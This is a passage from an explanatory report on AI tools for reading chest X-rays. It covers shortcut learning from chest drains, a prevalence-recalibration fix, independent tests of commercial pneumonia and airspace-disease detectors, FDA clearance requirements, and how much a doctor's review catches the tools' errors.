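*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, September 2026) describes a method that changes only the network's scores. A calibrated network should give higher scores to groups in which the disease is more common. If most training images with a drain show a collapsed lung and most images without one do not, the network will learn to treat the drain as evidence of a collapsed lung. The method recalibrates the scores separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups.

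The underlying formula converts a score r from a group with prevalence π to the score it would have at a prevalence of 50%:

(r/π) / (r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π)).

Suppose that 75% of the images with drains show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of the images without. A score of 0.5 then becomes 0.25 for an image with a drain and 0.75 for an image without one. The image without a drain scored 0.5 even though no drain raised its score, so it probably contains stronger signs of a collapsed lung.

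Kina and Petersen trained a network on CheXpert images with about this degree of skew. They tested it on 100 images, 25 for each of the four combinations of drain and disease.

| Images compared | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with a drain, no collapse without one | 0.995 | 0.73 |
| Collapsed lung without a drain, no collapse with one | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Before the correction, the network was almost perfect when the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis, and much worse than chance when it didn't. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a difference between groups, because only a misleading feature would make a network rank most pairs the wrong way round. The correction also shows that the network's reliance on drains had hidden the fact that it had learned something about collapsed lungs.

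Each AUROC in the table is based on only 25 images with the disease and 25 without, so the margin of error around 0.73 is about ±0.14. The researchers found a similar benefit on a second set of 100 images, but both test sets came from the same collections as the training images, so there was no external test.

The method also requires knowing whether each new patient's X-ray shows a drain. A hospital could get this from a radiologist or a drain detector, although the detector that Kina and Petersen trained to label their images had an AUROC of only 0.84. For pneumonia, the same correction could in principle use the type of scanner, which hospitals usually record. It could not directly correct for a new hospital, because the recalibration needs labelled images from each group. Domain adaptation can work without those labels, but it still needs images from the new hospital.

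## How commercial tools detect pneumonia in hospitals

Commercial tools often learn from far more images than the classifiers described so far, most of which researchers built for experiments. According to the consultancy Innolitics, for example, qXR-Detect was trained on about 2.5 million X-rays from the United States, the European Union, India, Vietnam and Brazil. More varied data could prevent some of the failures seen on public benchmarks, but commercial tools still produce many false alarms in independent tests, especially for patients with several diseases. These tests score only the tools' answers, so they do not show whether shortcuts cause the errors.

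### Four tools in Danish hospitals

In 2023, Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital in Copenhagen and his colleagues published a comparison of four commercial tools. According to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), the study used X-rays of 2,040 consecutive adults from four Danish hospitals, with a median age of 72. Diagnostic Imaging lists the tools as Annalise Enterprise CXR, Milvue's SmartUrgencies, Oxipit's ChestEye and Siemens Healthineers' AI-Rad Companion. The versions tested are now more than three years old, so the results may not apply to current products.

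Two thoracic radiologists labelled every image, and a third settled disagreements. They could consult each patient's earlier and later scans, which should make their labels more reliable than labels based on a single X-ray. The tools ran at the thresholds their makers had set.

Airspace disease was the closest finding to pneumonia, which the study did not test for by name. Pneumonia can cause this pattern, but so can fluid from heart failure. Airspace disease was present in 393 patients (19%). The table shows the range across the four tools.

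| Measure for airspace disease | Lowest to highest tool |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72% to 91% |
| Sensitivity when the airspace disease was faint | 33% to 61% |
| Specificity on X-rays with no more than one finding | 85% to 96% |
| Specificity on X-rays with four or more findings | 27% to 69% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 40% to 50% |

The published figures imply an overall specificity of between about 67% and 83%. Of the 1,647 X-rays without airspace disease, 421 had four or more findings. Every tool was at least twice as likely to raise a false alarm on these as on X-rays with at most one finding. The Kermany collection has only pneumonia and normal images, so a test on it cannot reveal this problem.

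Specificity was also lower on images taken from front to back, as is common with immobile patients. In one example, all four tools mistook scarring in a 71-year-old man's lungs for airspace disease. Scarring and pneumonia can look alike, so a tool can make this error without relying on a shortcut. All four also missed a faint pale area beside the heart of a 31-year-old woman who had been coughing for a month.

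The radiologists who had reported on the same X-rays in routine care missed about as many findings as the tools did but raised fewer false alarms. For a collapsed lung, 96% of the radiologists' positive reports were correct, compared with 56% to 86% of the tools' alarms. Plesner concluded that the tools could give radiologists a useful second look but should not make diagnoses on their own.

Oxipit, one of the makers, responded that human readers have clinical context and other data that the software lacks. This is a fair objection to the comparison, since the tools had only the image, but the false alarms are just as much of a problem for a hospital that installs the software. Plesner told Healio (2023) that tools given patient information and earlier X-rays would very likely match radiologists, though he called this "pure speculation".

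AuntMinnie's *AI proves useful for confirming negative findings on chest x-rays* describes a test of an earlier version of the Siemens tool on 499 patients from four hospitals. The tool found 88% of consolidations, while the radiology reports mentioned 78%. Higher sensitivity alone does not mean that the tool reads X-rays better than radiologists do.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of an alarm

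In the Danish study, about one patient in five had airspace disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a lower prevalence, even more of the alarms would have been false, as in the outpatient example at the start. If π is the prevalence, the share of "pneumonia" answers that are correct is

sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

In the audit by Vangala and colleagues, the network with the highest AUROC had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 62.6%. The table shows the formula's results at three levels of prevalence: that of the official test split, a round 10%, and the 4% from the outpatient example.

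| Prevalence | "Pneumonia" answers that are correct | "Normal" answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 82% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.9% |
| 4% | 10% | above 99.9% |

If 100 of 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the network would flag nearly all of those 100 and about 337 of the other 900. A doctor who treated everyone it flagged would unnecessarily treat more than three patients for each one who needed it. The network's "normal" results would be very reliable, so it would be more useful for ruling pneumonia out than for confirming it.

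The 23% is not a forecast for any particular hospital, because the calculation changes only the prevalence. In a real hospital, many patients without pneumonia have other heart or lung diseases, and the Danish results suggest that specificity would be lower among them. Sensitivity could also fall if more cases were faint on the X-ray.

### What the FDA requires before clearance

Makers of software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays usually seek clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the 510(k) process, which requires them to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The earlier product need not detect the same disease. For example, when the French company Gleamer applied for clearance of ChestView US, which marks consolidation and three other types of finding, it compared the tool with one that marks calcium deposits and widening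 in the aorta.

The FDA also requires evidence about accuracy. According to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a maker must show that doctors read images better with the software than without it. The test must include enough patients from important groups, such as those with other diseases, to estimate performance in each group. The maker can test doctors on stored X-rays rather than run a trial in a working hospital, and can select the X-rays so that disease is more common than usual. The FDA warns that doctors will probably perform differently in such a test than in practice.

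According to the FDA's public summary for ChestView US (2025), Gleamer tested the software without a radiologist on 3,884 cases, and it detected consolidation with an AUROC of 0.952. The software draws a solid box around a finding that scores above the higher of its two thresholds, and a dotted box around one that scores between them.

| Boxes counted as alarms for consolidation | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alarms at 10% prevalence |
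|---|---|---|---|
| Solid and dotted | 85.3% | 94.6% | 64% |
| Solid only | 61.0% | 98.5% | 82% |

At the 19% prevalence in the Danish study, about 79% of ChestView US's alarms at the lower threshold would be correct, compared with 40% to 50% for the four tools tested there. ChestView US may be better than those tools, or Gleamer's test cases may have been easier. The summary describes the cases as representative of the intended patients, but it does not give the number of hospitals they came from or indicate whether those hospitals also supplied training images, so it is unclear whether this was an external test.

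In the second part of the evidence, radiologists and emergency doctors read 240 cases with and without the software, at least a month apart. Radiologists' AUROC for consolidation was 0.059 higher with the software, and emergency doctors' was 0.099 higher. The FDA cleared the tool only for adults, so these results would not justify using it on children like those in the Kermany collection.

In September 2026, DeepHealth announced FDA clearance for Chest XRay, one of the first cleared chest X-ray tools built on a foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) lists four categories of finding: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities in the centre of the chest, and abnormalities in the space around the lungs. Pneumonia is not among them, so a doctor must still decide whether a consolidation the tool marks is pneumonia.

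No accuracy figures for the cleared product seem to be public yet. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes its functions but gives no test results. DeepHealth reports that European customers use the same underlying model for more than 2.8 million examinations a year, but this figure does not measure accuracy. According to AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI*, DeepHealth has acquired Gleamer. Gleamer's ChestView US covers the same four categories as the cleared product, but nothing published seems to confirm that the new product is based on it, so Gleamer's results cannot substitute for tests of the new product.

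In April 2026, the FDA refused a petition, filed in October 2025, to exempt some radiology software from review before sale. The exemption would have covered several device types, including ChestView US's, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, which counts at least 255 radiology AI devices cleared in 2025. RSNA had objected in its comments that trials following patients forward in time were still relatively scarce. In its refusal, the FDA cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring products after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

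### Does external testing catch the failures?

A product can pass an external test on AUROC and still raise many false alarms. This weakens the argument makers can offer that a poor score on a public benchmark matters little if a product has passed tests at outside hospitals and a doctor reviews its answers.

A 2026 trial protocol, *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, includes an external test of the software on 1,092 X-rays. For consolidation, the software had an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 70% and an accuracy of 74%. These figures imply that roughly 16% of the images showed consolidation and that only about 38% of the software's positive results were correct. The protocol acknowledges a gap between internal and external performance and calls for rigorous testing in real clinics. The trial will use a stepped-wedge design, in which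 groups of clinics start using the software at different times so that researchers can compare results before and after.

The reference labels and the testers' independence also affect how far an external test can be trusted. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, a Brazilian study of ChestEye, used language-model software to extract its reference labels from radiologists' reports, so the labels may contain errors like those in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. In *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays*, Castilla, D’Amorim and colleagues (2025) call their study independent, although several of them work for NeuralMed, whose system they tested. Their results may still be correct, but this connection is a reason to want a test by another group.

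Good results in adults may not carry over to young children in low-income countries, where pneumonia causes the most harm. Of the research models described earlier, those tested on children's X-rays from rural Bangladesh scored lowest, even after adaptation. A product for clinics in these countries would need a separate test on local children, using the clinics' own equipment.

### Does a doctor's review catch them?

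Some studies have found that doctors and software together do better than doctors alone. AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study* describes one in which a tool alone found 173 of 195 cases of pneumonia (89%). With its help, radiologists' sensitivity for pneumonia rose from 67% to 72%, and their specificity did not fall. The radiologists seem to have limited false alarms by reviewing the tool's results, but they probably also rejected many of its correct alarms.

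Doctors with less training in reading X-rays may gain more from the software. In Gleamer's study, emergency doctors improved more than radiologists. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* also reports a benefit for emergency doctors and notes that a radiologist's report can take hours. Software may therefore be most valuable where no radiologist is available, but its mistakes are also most likely to go unnoticed there.

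EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients, once alone and once with each of four commercial tools. They looked for five findings, including infiltrates. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. Some radiologists became less accurate at detecting nodules and fluid around the lungs with some tools because they reported more false positives.

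Four of the five radiologists nevertheless felt more confident with the software, and three read faster, saving 6 to 17 seconds per case. They may have been faster partly because they had already seen the images. The sessions were only 14 days apart, while the FDA recommends at least four weeks. The Munich study included consecutive patients, as in ordinary practice, whereas makers may select cases for their studies. This could partly explain why the results differ, as could differences in the tools and the readers' experience.

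The false positives in Munich suggest that some doctors accept wrong answers from the software that they would not have given themselves. The randomised study of clinicians described earlier found the same problem with deliberately biased predictions. A doctor's review is still a safeguard, but it is weakest when the software's errors seem plausible.

Even an accurate tool may not change what happens to patients. In the LungIMPACT trial, five NHS trusts in the UK switched a tool called qXR on or off at random each day. When it was on, it moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found no significant effect on the pathway to a lung cancer diagnosis. The delays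 may have arisen elsewhere in the pathway, where reading X-rays sooner could not help.

The result could be different for pneumonia, where a doctor can start treatment the same day. AuntMinnieEurope's *SERAM 2026* reports that a Spanish hospital had fewer referrals to lung specialists, with no increase in CT scans, after it installed a tool that detects consolidation and other findings. That study compared the periods before and after installation, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed. A randomised trial would provide better evidence. Duke University has registered one that covers both pneumonia and lung cancer, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Trial of Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiography*. The university plans to measure clinical outcomes and costs as well as the effect of AI-assisted reports.
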